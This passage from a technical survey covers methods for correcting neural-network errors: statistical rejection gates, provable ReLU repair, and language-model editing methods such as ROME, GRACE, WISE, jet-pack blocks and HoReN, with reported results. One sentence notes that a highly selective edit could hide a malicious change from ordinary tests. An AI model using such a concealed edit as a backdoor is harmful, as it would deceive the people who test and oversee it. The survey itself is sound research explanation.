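Performance collapsed with 300 clusters and 300 components. Each cluster contained only about 170 images on average, too few to reliably estimate a covariance matrix for 300 components. Because 170 points can vary along at most 169 independent directions, the matrix showed no variation in the remaining 131. The whitening may also have contributed, because only the first 20 components met the usual safeguard of having at least a tenth of the largest variance.

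The emotion experiment by Lebedev and colleagues, unlike the CIFAR-10 study, includes a comparison with full training. It used RAF-DB, which contains 15,339 photographs of faces, and left out each of seven emotions in turn. The researchers used separate photographs to train the network, train the corrector and run the tests. Their corrector uses gradient boosting on signals from all the main parts of the network. It can therefore learn more complicated boundaries than a Fisher rule, but it cannot be calculated in one step, which was the original appeal of correctors.

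The network could never output the missing emotion, so every face showing it was an error, and gain is simply the share of those faces that the corrector recovered. The last column is an estimate from the paper's gain and false-positive rates:

| Missing emotion | Examples for the corrector | Gain | Recognised after full training | Average harm | New labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
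| Surprise | 426 | 52% | 78% | 2.1% | 79% |
| Fear | 101 | 24% | 43% | 0.1% | 85% |
| Disgust | 208 | 48% | 74% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Happiness | 1,477 | 81% | 90% | 4.8% | 85% |
| Sadness | 616 | 24% | 78% | 1.2% | 67% |
| Anger | 216 | 20% | 67% | 0.4% | 86% |
| Neutral | 791 | 59% | 90% | 3.6% | 68% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the recovered share for happiness as 77%. Average retention ranged from 95.2% to 99.9%. These averages slightly understate the harm because they include the missing emotion, which had no correct answers to lose. Excluding it raises the average harm for happiness from 4.8% to 5.6%.

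Full training did better than the corrector on every emotion, but by very different amounts. The number of examples does not explain the differences. The corrector had about as many examples of disgust as of anger, but it recovered more than twice as large a share of the disgusted faces as of the angry ones. It had three times as many examples of sadness as of disgust, yet it recovered only half as large a share of the sad faces. The features that the network learned from the other six emotions may distinguish some missing emotions better than others.

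The base rate also affected the results for disgust. Only 6% of the faces in the test set were disgusted, so although the corrector wrongly applied this label to just 2.9% of the other faces, about half of its "disgust" labels were wrong.

The harm was concentrated in particular pairs of emotions. The corrector for neutral faces turned 11.9% of the correct answers on sad faces into errors, and the corrector for happiness did the same to 9.7% of those on angry faces. The corrector for surprise did so to 10.2% of those on fearful faces, but this was only about five photographs because the test set contained so few fearful faces.

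### Corrections from a phone's user

In *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices*, Paramonov, Tsalikidis and colleagues (2025) obtained much higher gains with a simpler method. Their system, developed largely at Samsung, recognises objects on a phone. A small network turns each photograph into a feature vector, and a program finds the nearest stored example vector, called a prototype, and answers with its class. Each class starts with three prototypes. When the user corrects a mistake, the program stores that photograph's vector as another prototype of the right class.

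The network itself doesn't change. A new prototype can alter an answer only when it is closer to the input than all the others, so it serves as both gate and replacement rule. On Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, the system was right 90.6% of the time before correction. Adding examples had these effects:

| Examples per class | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
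| 1 | 51.1% | 0.018% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 0.237% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 0.870% |

Paramonov and colleagues don't state whether they left the users' examples out of the scoring, which matters because a stored photograph would always match itself. Results for a weaker network suggest that they did. With one example per class, the correction fixed only 0.6% of that network's errors. Food-101 has 1,000 photographs per class, so if the test set held 15% of them and included the examples, the examples alone would have made up about 4% of the errors, and all of them would have been fixed. However, the photographs for correction and testing came from the same collection, and photographs from a user's own kitchen may differ more from the training data.

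The comparison between networks also shows how much a corrector depends on the features it receives:

| Network supplying the features | Accuracy before correction | Errors fixed with one example per class |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained only on food | 82.6% | 0.6% |
| Large general network | 76.4% | 48.7% |
| Large network after further training on food | 92.4% | 15.1% |
| Small network trained to imitate the previous one | 90.6% | 51.1% |

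The most accurate network was harder to correct than the small network that imitated it. The small network was 1.8 points less accurate, but a single example per class fixed more than three times as large a share of its errors. Paramonov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. In their account, training on food made the large network better at the task but made its features harder to adapt to the remaining mistakes.

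## Can a correction be guaranteed without assumptions about the data distribution?

The separation theorems limit false alarms only if the data have a high intrinsic dimension and no dense lumps, and an engineer can't rule out such lumps by checking a sample. Two kinds of guarantee avoid these conditions. A statistical guarantee uses recorded errors to predict how often a gate will catch new ones. Provable repair analyses the network's arithmetic and changes its output for a whole region of inputs.

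### A threshold set from recorded errors

Tyukin and colleagues build a separate gate for each label that the base model can output. For each label, the engineer collects cases in which the base model gave that label correctly and cases in which it gave it wrongly. The gate then takes three steps to build and use:

1. Turn each feature vector into a single number, its score, with a formula that tends to give correct answers higher scores. A Fisher discriminant is one option.
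2. Choose a share Δ, such as 90%, and set the threshold at the score that this share of the recorded errors does not exceed.
3. When the base model gives this label to a new input, reject the answer if the input's score is at or below the threshold.

With Δ = 90%, the gate rejects at least 90% of the recorded errors by construction. New errors may score differently, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, first published in 1956, limits the difference. Let F(s) be the share of n recorded errors that score s or less, and P(s) the probability that a new error does. For any margin ε:

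- chance that F and P differ by more than ε at any score ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

With 100 errors, for example, the chance of a gap above 0.15 is at most 2.2%. The inequality holds for every distribution, and the length of the feature vector doesn't matter because the calculation uses only the scores.

The guarantee for rejecting errors follows in two steps. If F and P are within ε of each other, the gate rejects a new error with a probability of at least Δ − ε. They are that close with a probability of at least 1 − 2 × exp(−2nε²). Multiplying the two gives:

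- chance of rejecting a new error ≥ (Δ − ε) × (1 − 2 × exp(−2nε²))

The engineer can use the ε that makes the right side largest. With Δ = 90% and 100 errors, the best ε is about 0.15, and the guarantee is 0.75 × 0.978, or about 0.73. With 1,000 errors, the guarantee rises to 0.84.

This is an average over all the sets of errors the engineer might have recorded, so a gate built from an unlucky set can do worse.

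A high rejection rate alone is worth little. If the score were a random number, the gate would still reject about 90% of new errors, but it would also reject about 90% of correct answers. The engineer therefore needs a second guarantee, based on the recorded correct answers. Suppose there are m of them and the threshold rejects a share a. If the gap is at most ε, the gate rejects a new correct answer with a probability of at most a + ε. Otherwise it might reject every one. Adding the two risks gives:

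- chance of keeping a new correct answer ≥ 1 − a − ε − 2 × exp(−2mε²)

The table shows both guarantees. The last column is the amount to subtract from the share of recorded correct answers that the gate keeps.

| Recorded cases | Guaranteed rejection of errors, Δ = 90% | Subtract from share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

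If a gate keeps 60% of 1,000 recorded correct answers, it is guaranteed to keep at least 54% of new ones. The engineer can calculate the rejection guarantee before collecting any data, but the guarantee for correct answers depends on how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### A test on broken pottery

Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on photographs of Roman pottery fragments. The base model had to identify which of five vessel forms a fragment came from. Two of the forms had fewer than 750 training photographs each, so the researchers first trained it on synthetic images. It still labelled only about 42% of the 887 test photographs correctly, and it assigned almost two-thirds of them to a single form, Dr37.

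The researchers built the gates from another 3,540 photographs, on which the network had made 2,012 errors. They compressed its 512 features to 14 principal components and used Fisher discriminants to calculate the scores. In the test, the corrected system kept 157 answers, of which 69% were right. It rejected about 90% of the errors, but also about 71% of the correct answers. The last column of this table follows from the paper's counts and recall figures:

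| Label | Recorded errors | Guaranteed limit on errors accepted | Errors accepted in test | Correct answers kept in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr27 | 288 | 19% | 12% | 29% |
| Dr33 | 53 | 43% | 31% | 73% |
| Dr35 | 64 | 39% | 58% | 81% |
| Dr37 | 1,562 | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Dr38 | 45 | 46% | 73% | 84% |

For Dr35 and Dr38, the gates accepted more errors than the guarantee allows. Tyukin and colleagues think this is because the test set contained only 12 errors labelled Dr35 and 15 labelled Dr38. If the true rates were exactly at the limits, results at least this bad would occur by chance about 14% of the time for Dr35 and 3% for Dr38.

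Another likely cause is that the researchers had so few photographs that they used the same ones to choose the scoring formula and to set the threshold. The theorem requires the engineer to choose the formula without using the data that set the threshold. A Fisher discriminant with 14 coefficients can fit accidental features of 45 errors, which makes those errors look easier to detect than new ones. The researchers chose Fisher discriminants partly because they expected this method to limit the effect.

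Under the paper's method, the thresholds should have let through at most 116 of the 2,012 recorded errors, but its table shows 147.

An operator may want one guarantee for all five labels together. Weighting each limit by its label's share of the errors gives a guaranteed rejection rate of about 87%. The paper uses a different formula whose weights add up to four for five labels, so it can produce a probability above 1.

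### What the statistical guarantee still assumes

The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the recorded cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. Consecutive video frames are not independent. A thousand frames of one lamp post provide hardly more evidence than a single frame, although the formula would count them as 1,000 errors. The engineer must also have chosen the base model, its features and the scoring formula without using the recorded cases. Splitting the cases into two groups, one for choosing the scoring formula and one for setting the threshold, meets the last requirement but weakens the guarantee.

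Changes in the data over time are harder to handle. *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina et al., 2024), a journal version of the work, extends the method to cases where some classes become more or less common, and applies it to moderating the answers of language models. But if the inputs within a class change, the engineer has to update or replace the corrector.

The conference paper's bounds don't fully cover changes in class frequency when there are more than two classes. Fragments wrongly labelled Dr37 can come from any of the other four forms. If one of those forms becomes more common, the mix of errors under that label changes, which can change the share of those errors that falls below the threshold. The guarantee for correct answers doesn't have this problem, because every fragment correctly labelled Dr37 comes from that one form.

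### Selective classification and conformal prediction

Letting a model abstain is an old idea, now usually called selective classification. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when the probability of each class is known. The system should abstain when the chance of an error exceeds the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error. Tyukin and colleagues designed their method for engineers who know neither the probabilities nor the penalties.

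Work on selective classification usually reports the share of inputs the system answers and the error rate among those answers. The pottery system rejected 90% of the base model's errors, but it answered 18% of the inputs, and 31% of those answers were wrong. The error rate was this high because the base model was wrong more often than right and the gates also rejected most of its correct answers. An operator who needs reliable answers therefore has to check that error rate as well as the share of errors caught.

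A guarantee on that error rate also depends on stable data. Changes between training and test data alter the shape of the score distribution, according to *Toward reliable false discovery rate control in classification problems under distribution shift*, a 2026 paper in *PLOS ONE*. A threshold chosen for the old scores may then no longer give the intended error rate.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses an argument about ranks. Suppose an engineer has 100 recorded errors and a new one arrives from the same source. If the engineer sorts all 101 by score, the new error is equally likely to be in any position. The chance that it scores no higher than the 90th recorded error is therefore at least 90/101, or about 89%.

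The gate is the same as before, with the threshold at the 90th percentile, but the guarantee rises from 73% to 89%, or from 84% to 89.9% with 1,000 errors. It is higher because the rank argument covers only the one threshold the gate uses, while the inequality from Tyukin and colleagues covers all possible thresholds at once. They write that their inequality is tight and that only extra information about the distribution could improve it, which is true for a bound on all thresholds. Their inequality is useful when the engineer compares many thresholds on the same data before choosing one, because the rank argument requires the percentile to be fixed in advance.

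### Repairing a network made of linear pieces

Provable repair starts from the network's structure. Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear formula. A ReLU network therefore divides its inputs into linear regions, which have flat boundaries and a separate formula for each region. A linear formula reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners of a region, so checking the corners is enough to prove that the output stays within given limits for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region.

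Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use this property in a method called REASSURE. Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

- y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The specification requires an output between 0 and 2, but the input (0.9, 0.9) gives 2.6. Both neurons are positive there, so the formula for that region is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The region has four corners, with these outputs:

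| Corner | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.33 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |

The repair adds a linear function p that brings every corner within the limits while keeping the largest change as small as possible. Finding p means solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently. One solution is p = −(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/3, which multiplies every output in the region by two-thirds and so brings the output for the faulty input to 1.73. The paper prints a different function, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, which fixes the high outputs but gives −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), below the lower limit.

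Adding p everywhere would change the other regions too, so REASSURE also needs a gate. Fu and Li build it from ReLU neurons and call it a support network. For each boundary, let d measure how far an input is on the inner side, with negative values outside. The support network calculates:

- ReLU(γd + 1) − ReLU(γd)

This equals 1 on the inner side and falls to 0 once d reaches −1/γ. The network adds the results for all the boundaries, subtracts one less than the number of boundaries, and applies ReLU again. The final value, g, is 1 only if the input is on the inner side of every boundary. The complete patch is:

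- ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

where K is at least as large as p can get in either direction. When g = 1 the patch equals p, and when g = 0 it equals zero. In between, a narrow strip around the region keeps the output from jumping. A larger γ makes the strip narrower.

### Sound, complete and local

Fu and Li claim three main properties for REASSURE:

- **Sound** means that the repaired network meets the specification on all the faulty inputs it was supposed to fix.
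- **Complete** means that the method can always find a repair.
- **Local** means that the output stays exactly the same in every linear region that doesn't touch the repaired one.

They also give a proof that, with a large enough γ, neighbouring regions that met the specification before the repair still meet it afterwards.

Other researchers dispute the first two properties. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, state that REASSURE has been shown to be unsound and incomplete, citing an analysis by Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Both papers present competing methods, but soundness is a mathematical question, so an engineer should verify a REASSURE repair separately before relying on it.

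Meeting a specification can also reduce the quality of outputs that were already acceptable. In the two-input example, the repair changed the output at (0.5, 0.5) from 1 to 0.67. The specification allows both values, but the original may have been more accurate. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports this problem in controllers for assistive devices. REASSURE satisfied the constraints in the repaired regions but made the network perform significantly worse there.

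In Fu and Li's own experiments, REASSURE fixed every chosen error with few side effects. They first repaired a network that reads handwritten digits and started with 98.0% accuracy. The table compares REASSURE with ordinary fine-tuning and with the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier form of provable repair:

| Errors repaired | REASSURE | Fine-tuning | Sotoudeh and Thakur |
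|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 78.6% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 67.0% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 81.9% | 96.1% |

The errors came from the 10,000 test images, so repairing 100 errors raises accuracy by one percentage point even if nothing else changes. Accuracy rose by exactly that amount with REASSURE, and the smaller repairs show the same pattern. The patches preserved the correct answers, but there is no sign that they fixed any other errors. Retraining on the original data plus the errors did about as well, although it changed the network's outputs on other images more.

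Larger regions are possible when a network has few inputs. Fu and Li also repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network with three inputs and about 3,000 weights. The network should advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, but it broke this rule in 87 linear regions. REASSURE repaired all of them in about 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. The researchers also checked 79 regions where the network already followed the mirror-image rule, and it still followed that rule in all of them after the repair. However, the patches add an average of 66 weights per region, so together they have almost twice as many weights as the original network.

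For large images, a patch that starts at the input would be very large. Fu and Li therefore attached patches to a late layer of an image classifier with about 60 million weights. These patches needed about 500,000 new weights on average, around 0.1% of what a patch at the input would need. Each patch covers a region of feature vectors instead of a region of images, so it can affect images that look quite different but have similar features. After 50 repairs, accuracy had fallen from 83.1% to 81.3%.

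### How far does provable repair scale?

Much of the later work changes the network's weights instead of adding a patch. Tao and colleagues explain that this is difficult because neurons may switch between zero and positive when the weights change. Finding a repair then becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their method requires each neuron to stay in a chosen state for the inputs under repair. This reduces the problem to a linear program that finds a small change to the weights, but the requirement can rule out some repairs.

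In one example, a network takes a single input, and its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 when the input is −1.5 or −0.5. The original network outputs 0.25 and −0.25 at these points. Changing one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the final constant from −0.5 to −0.2 makes the outputs 0.1 and −0.1. The repair is guaranteed at these two points, but it is not local, because every input uses the final constant. The output at 4, for example, changes from 0.5 to 0.8.

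The 2023 method can also repair a whole region, but it needs a list of all the region's corners, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Tao and Thakur's 2024 method, PREPARED, doesn't need this list. It calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the region, expresses them in terms of the new weights, and solves a linear program. On benchmarks from a competition for network verification, it succeeded in all 423 cases that required one property, taking at most 45 seconds each. Two alternatives that combined earlier methods with a verifier solved 185 and 117. The benchmarks had no data to measure whether the repairs reduced accuracy.

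Tao and Thakur measured this cost on other networks. They made image classifiers label 50 fog-corrupted photographs correctly, even after any tiny change to the pixels, and did the same for sentences in a language network called BERT by allowing small changes to its numerical input:

| Network | Repairs guaranteed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 17.2 million weights | 50 of 50 | 79.2% | 75.3% |
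| Image classifier, 51.9 million weights | 50 of 50 | 28.9% | 28.2% |
| BERT, 12 layers | 66 of 66 | 84.1% | 83.5% |

The first image classifier lost about four points, which shows the risk of changing shared weights even when the repair is guaranteed. But the edits also generalised to variants of the repaired photographs, with the two classifiers labelling 189 and 149 of 200 correctly.

By 2025, provable editing had reached much larger language models, but with a narrower guarantee. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) edits Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models to control their gradients, which measure how strongly an output responds to each part of the input. Each guarantee applies to a single input rather than a region of inputs, and covers the gradient, not the answer. The method can handle large models because it can leave all but the last few layers unchanged.

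Two more papers also limit the repair to the last layer. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still has to solve an NP-hard problem, but the number of variables responsible for most of the difficulty doesn't grow with the size of the model. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a safety certificate, a function that proves a controlled system stays out of dangerous states. The method checks the certificate at a finite grid of points and adds a margin for how much the certificate can change between points. A single repair then covers the whole continuous region, whereas existing methods alternate between repairing the network and searching for new failures. The number of grid points can grow very quickly with the number of inputs, so grids suit controllers better than image models.

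The larger obstacle for language models may be writing the specification. An engineer can specify when an aircraft should turn right, but Tao and Thakur acknowledge that defining safety properties for a chatbot may be hard or impossible. Patches for individual wrong answers avoid this problem by targeting particular requests.

### Inputs that nobody has recorded

If errors keep coming from the same source, the statistical guarantee lets an engineer state in advance how many of them the gate should catch, including errors unlike any recorded one. But it doesn't show which errors will get through, and those may be the most dangerous. Neither this guarantee nor the separation theorems cover inputs that an attacker designs.

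A sound repair covers every input in its region, however rare, including those an attacker chooses. A local patch doesn't change the network outside the region and the strip around it, so errors there remain. The benefit of a repair therefore depends on the size of its region. In the collision-avoidance network, 87 regions covered all the known violations of a rule, but in the digit network, 100 repairs apparently fixed only the 100 images the researchers had selected. This makes repair better suited to rules an engineer can state in advance. A statistical gate is better suited to tasks such as identifying pottery, where an expert can judge individual answers but can't describe all the right ones mathematically.

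*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) estimates what proportion of inputs satisfies a specification instead of checking only the worst case. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses random sampling because exact calculation is intractable, and its guarantees hold with high probability. These verification methods find where a network meets its specification but do not repair it. To predict errors in service from such a proportion, an engineer also needs to know how real inputs are distributed across the input region.

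## How can a single wrong answer of a language model be patched?

An operator who can't write a specification for a chatbot can still record a question it got wrong, along with the right answer. Researchers call the task of correcting one such answer at a time model editing, and they usually score it in three ways:

- **Reliability** is the share of edited questions that the model now answers as intended.
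- **Generalisation** is the same share for rewordings of those questions.
- **Locality** is the share of unrelated questions on which the answer stays the same.

### Why direct weight edits act on every input

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block. Its neurons turn the feature vector into a list of activations a, and a matrix W turns the activations into the block's output, Wa. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, corrects a fact by changing the matrix in one layer to:

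- W + uvᵀ

The vector v responds to the activations that the subject of the fact produces, and u carries the correction. For an input with activations a, the block's output changes by u × (v·a). If v·a is 1 for the edited question and 0.02 for an unrelated one, the unrelated question receives 2% of the correction. That may be harmless, but the change is exactly zero only when v and a are at right angles. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, makes many edits at once by changing several layers in a similar way. Sutton and colleagues conclude that it does not appear possible to guarantee that an individual edit of this kind is safe. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would turn the 0.02 in the example above into zero.

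A correction affects other questions about the same subject much more often than questions about different subjects. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, used MEMIT to edit facts in three models, then tested them with a different question about the same subject. In 70% to 75% of cases, the model preferred the newly inserted answer to the right one. For example, after a correction to someone's birthplace, the model might name a city when asked about that person's employer. When the question was about the same kind of fact but a different subject, the model preferred the inserted answer in 18% to 21% of cases.

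### Early gated designs

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores each edit as text and leaves the base model unchanged. A small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to a new question. If the highest probability is at least 50%, a second small model reads the corresponding edit and the question and writes the answer. Otherwise, the base model answers.

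Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC with ten edits at a time on a model with 770 million weights. Their harder test included true-or-false questions and facts that follow logically from the edit, such as which country a newly named prime minister governs. SERAC answered 91% of these questions correctly and changed 3% of the answers that the edits should not have affected. With a simpler gate, which looked for a stored feature vector close to the new one, accuracy was 94% on plain rewordings but only 52% on the harder test.

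SERAC's gate, a classifier, was its weak part. On the hardest questions within an edit's scope, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, while the second model answered 98.7% correctly. In Polat and colleagues' chemistry system, too, detection limited the benefit more than replacement did. SERAC's classifier also needs example edits to train on.

Transformer-Patcher, from Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, adds one neuron to the model's last layer for each wrong token. If q is the feature vector entering the feed-forward block, the neuron adds this to the block's output:

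- σ(k·q + c) × v

Here σ is ReLU or a similar function. The vector k and the constant c form a linear gate, and v is the replacement rule. Training makes the neuron fire on the mistake and stay inactive on 40,000 stored feature vectors from other inputs. On a small question-answering model, the patches fixed 82% of rewordings, and the model kept 99.7% of its accuracy on its training questions. Without the stored vectors, they fixed 94% of rewordings, but the model kept only 7% of that accuracy.

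*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a list of entries to one layer and needs no stored examples of other inputs. Each entry has a key (the feature vector of the input that went wrong), a value (the vector the layer should output instead) and a radius. If a new feature vector lies within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that key's value. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

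When a new correction falls close to an existing key, GRACE compares the two answers. If they match, it enlarges the existing radius instead of adding an entry. If they differ, it adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. A larger starting radius covers more rewordings but interferes more with other inputs.

In one test on a small question-answering model, GRACE handled 1,000 edits with 137 keys. The model's F1 score on older questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69.

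*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed to keep this protection while catching more rewordings. It copies the matrix W from one feed-forward block and trains only the copy, W′, on the edits. For each input, it calculates ‖a(W′ − W)‖, which measures how much the outputs of the two matrices differ. If this value exceeds the lowest one recorded for any edit, the model uses the copy. Training raises the value for edited questions and lowers it for unrelated ones.

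After 1,000 edits to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, WISE answered 72% of rewordings as intended, compared with 8% for GRACE. WISE was less reliable on the original wordings, at 77% compared with 93% for GRACE. Both methods had a locality of 100%.

### The jet-pack block

Sutton and colleagues combine many single-prompt gates in one extra block, which they call a jet-pack. The engineer inserts it between existing blocks or alongside one of them. It takes a feature vector x and returns:

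- J(x) = x + W₂σ(W₁ρ(x) + b)

The calculation has four steps:

1. **Centring.** The block calculates ρ(x) = (x − μ)/‖x − μ‖, where μ is the mean feature vector of a sample of general text, such as sentences from Wikipedia. The result always has length 1. Subtracting the mean removes what most feature vectors have in common, which would otherwise make unrelated prompts look alike.
2. **Detection.** Each row of W₁ is a multiple of the centred feature vector of one recorded prompt, taken at its last token. Multiplying by W₁ therefore compares the new input with every recorded prompt at once.
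3. **Threshold.** The vector b subtracts a constant from each result, and σ, which is ReLU here, turns anything negative into zero.
4. **Correction.** Each column of W₂ belongs to one prompt. If that prompt's result is positive, the block adds a multiple of the column to x.

In the experiments, each row was 10,000 times the stored vector, and each entry of b was −9,950. The recorded prompt has a cosine of 1 with its stored vector and scores 10,000 − 9,950 = 50, so the gate opens. A prompt with a cosine of 0.99 scores 9,900 − 9,950 = −50, which ReLU turns into zero. The gate opens only when the cosine exceeds 0.995, or an angle below about 5.7 degrees.

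The engineer adjusts each column of W₂ by gradient descent until the rest of the model produces the corrected answer. When every gate is closed, J(x) equals x, so the block changes nothing.

To remove an edit, the engineer deletes its row of W₁, its entry in b and its column of W₂. The other edits keep working because each contributes a separate term to the sum. The engineer can also compare the rows to find edits that would trigger each other, then delete one or tighten its threshold.

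For vectors of length 1, a cosine above 0.995 is the same as a distance below 0.1. A jet-pack gate is therefore similar to a GRACE entry with a fixed radius, but it uses only standard network operations.

An edit can also replace the neuron with the smallest input weights in an existing block. In GPT-J, this lowered the score on a small science test from 48.90% to 48.44%. Setting the same neuron to zero without adding an edit had the same effect, so the drop came from losing the neuron rather than from the edit.

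The same selectivity could hide a malicious change from ordinary tests.

### How rarely does a random prompt trigger an edit?

Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms that depends on the intrinsic dimension n, which reflects how rarely two random prompts have similar feature vectors. Let p be the probability that a random prompt opens the gate of one particular edit. The limit follows in three steps:

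1. Two independent random prompts both open the gate with probability p².
2. When they do, each lies within 5.7 degrees of the stored vector. They are then within about 11.5 degrees of each other, which means a cosine of at least 0.98.
3. At this threshold, a random pair is that close with probability 2^(−(1+n)), by the definition of n. So p² cannot exceed this value.

Taking the square root gives:

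- p ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2)

If n is 25, the limit is 2⁻¹³, or about 1 in 8,000. At their chosen layers, Sutton and colleagues measured lower values of n, between about 14 and 21, which give limits between roughly 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000.

A wider gate makes the guaranteed limit much weaker. Lowering the cosine threshold from 0.995 to 0.95 raised it to about 10% or more in most layers of most models.

The limit holds for any prompt the engineer stores, but it applies to each edit separately. With 4,000 edits and a limit of 1 in 2,000 for each, the limits add up to 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the block as a whole.

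### Tests with thousands of corrections

The measured false-alarm rates were much better than this. Sutton and colleagues built jet-packs that made 1,000 or 4,000 corrections at once to Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, whose internal design differs from that of the other two. The corrections were for short factual statements that the models had completed wrongly. They tried layers at different depths and found very few false alarms and hardly any change in how the models continued other text. The exception was Mamba's early layers, where many more gates opened on prompts meant for other gates. Intrinsic dimension was also low there, as the theorem would suggest.

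Overall, edits worked best about halfway through a model, where intrinsic dimension was highest. When the researchers made edits one at a time inside existing blocks, a vector that produced the corrected answer was also generally harder to find in early layers.

They also tried 10,000 corrections at one layer of each model:

| Model and layer | Corrections that worked | Other statements that opened any gate | Guaranteed limit for a single gate |
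|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 99.8% | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 100% | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 100% | 0.06% | 0.48% |

All 10,000 gates together caused fewer false alarms than the theorem allows for one. No Wikipedia passage in the test opened a gate.

The success rates are less informative because the researchers included only corrections that had already worked on their own. The rates show that the edits rarely interfered with one another, not that every wrong answer can be fixed. The researchers counted a correction as successful if, given exactly the recorded prompt, the model's first token was right and the intended answer appeared somewhere in its output.

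### Do the corrections survive rewording?

The selectivity bound applies to random prompts, not to rewordings of the patched question. A useful gate should also open for those rewordings. Sutton and colleagues did not measure whether theirs does, because they designed each edit to change the answer to a single prompt.

GRACE, with its similar gate, offers the closest evidence. Hartvigsen and colleagues reported that it could handle new rewordings, but in that experiment the stream of edits contained other rewordings of the same questions. GRACE could use them to enlarge its radii. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, gave each method one prompt per correction and tested it on another wording. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

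| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| GRACE | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| WISE | 62% | 59% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| UltraEdit | 88% | 86% | 54% |
| HoReN | 99% | 93% | 99% |

AlphaEdit and UltraEdit are newer methods that change the model's weights. They worked well on reworded questions but altered many unrelated answers. GRACE altered few unrelated answers but worked poorly on reworded questions.

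HoReN is a gated method that did well on all three measures. Like a jet-pack, it scales feature vectors to length 1 and opens a gate when the cosine with a stored key is high enough. Before making that comparison, it moves the new vector part of the way towards the stored keys it most resembles. In simplified form, the moved vector is:

- (1 − γ)q + γ(p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + …)

where q is the new vector, k₁, k₂ and so on are the keys, and γ sets the size of the step. The weights p add up to 1 and are largest for the most similar keys. A reworded question usually has one clear match, so it moves towards the right key. An unrelated question resembles many keys weakly and hardly moves. Fang and colleagues take only one step, because they prove that repeating it indefinitely would draw every input towards the stored keys, including unrelated ones.

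HoReN kept all three scores above 89% through 50,000 edits. This shows that a gate can recognise rewordings without losing locality, at least when the unrelated questions differ clearly from the edited ones, as they do in this test.

Some recent weight-editing methods also withstand repeated editing much better than ROME. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) calls methods that take earlier edits into account the current state of the art and finds them reliable over thousands of edits. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) finds that after 2,000 edits, GRACE still generalises poorly to rewordings, although it has the best locality of the established methods.

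### What happens under realistic conditions?

Even reliability scores near 100% can mislead. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a Llama 2 chat model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, although earlier tests had suggested about 96%. ROME fixed 58.5% of the answers, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%.

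The researchers then used Llama 3 8B to find which parts of the earlier tests had inflated the scores. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more. "Fine-tuning" here means a version adapted for editing.

| Test condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
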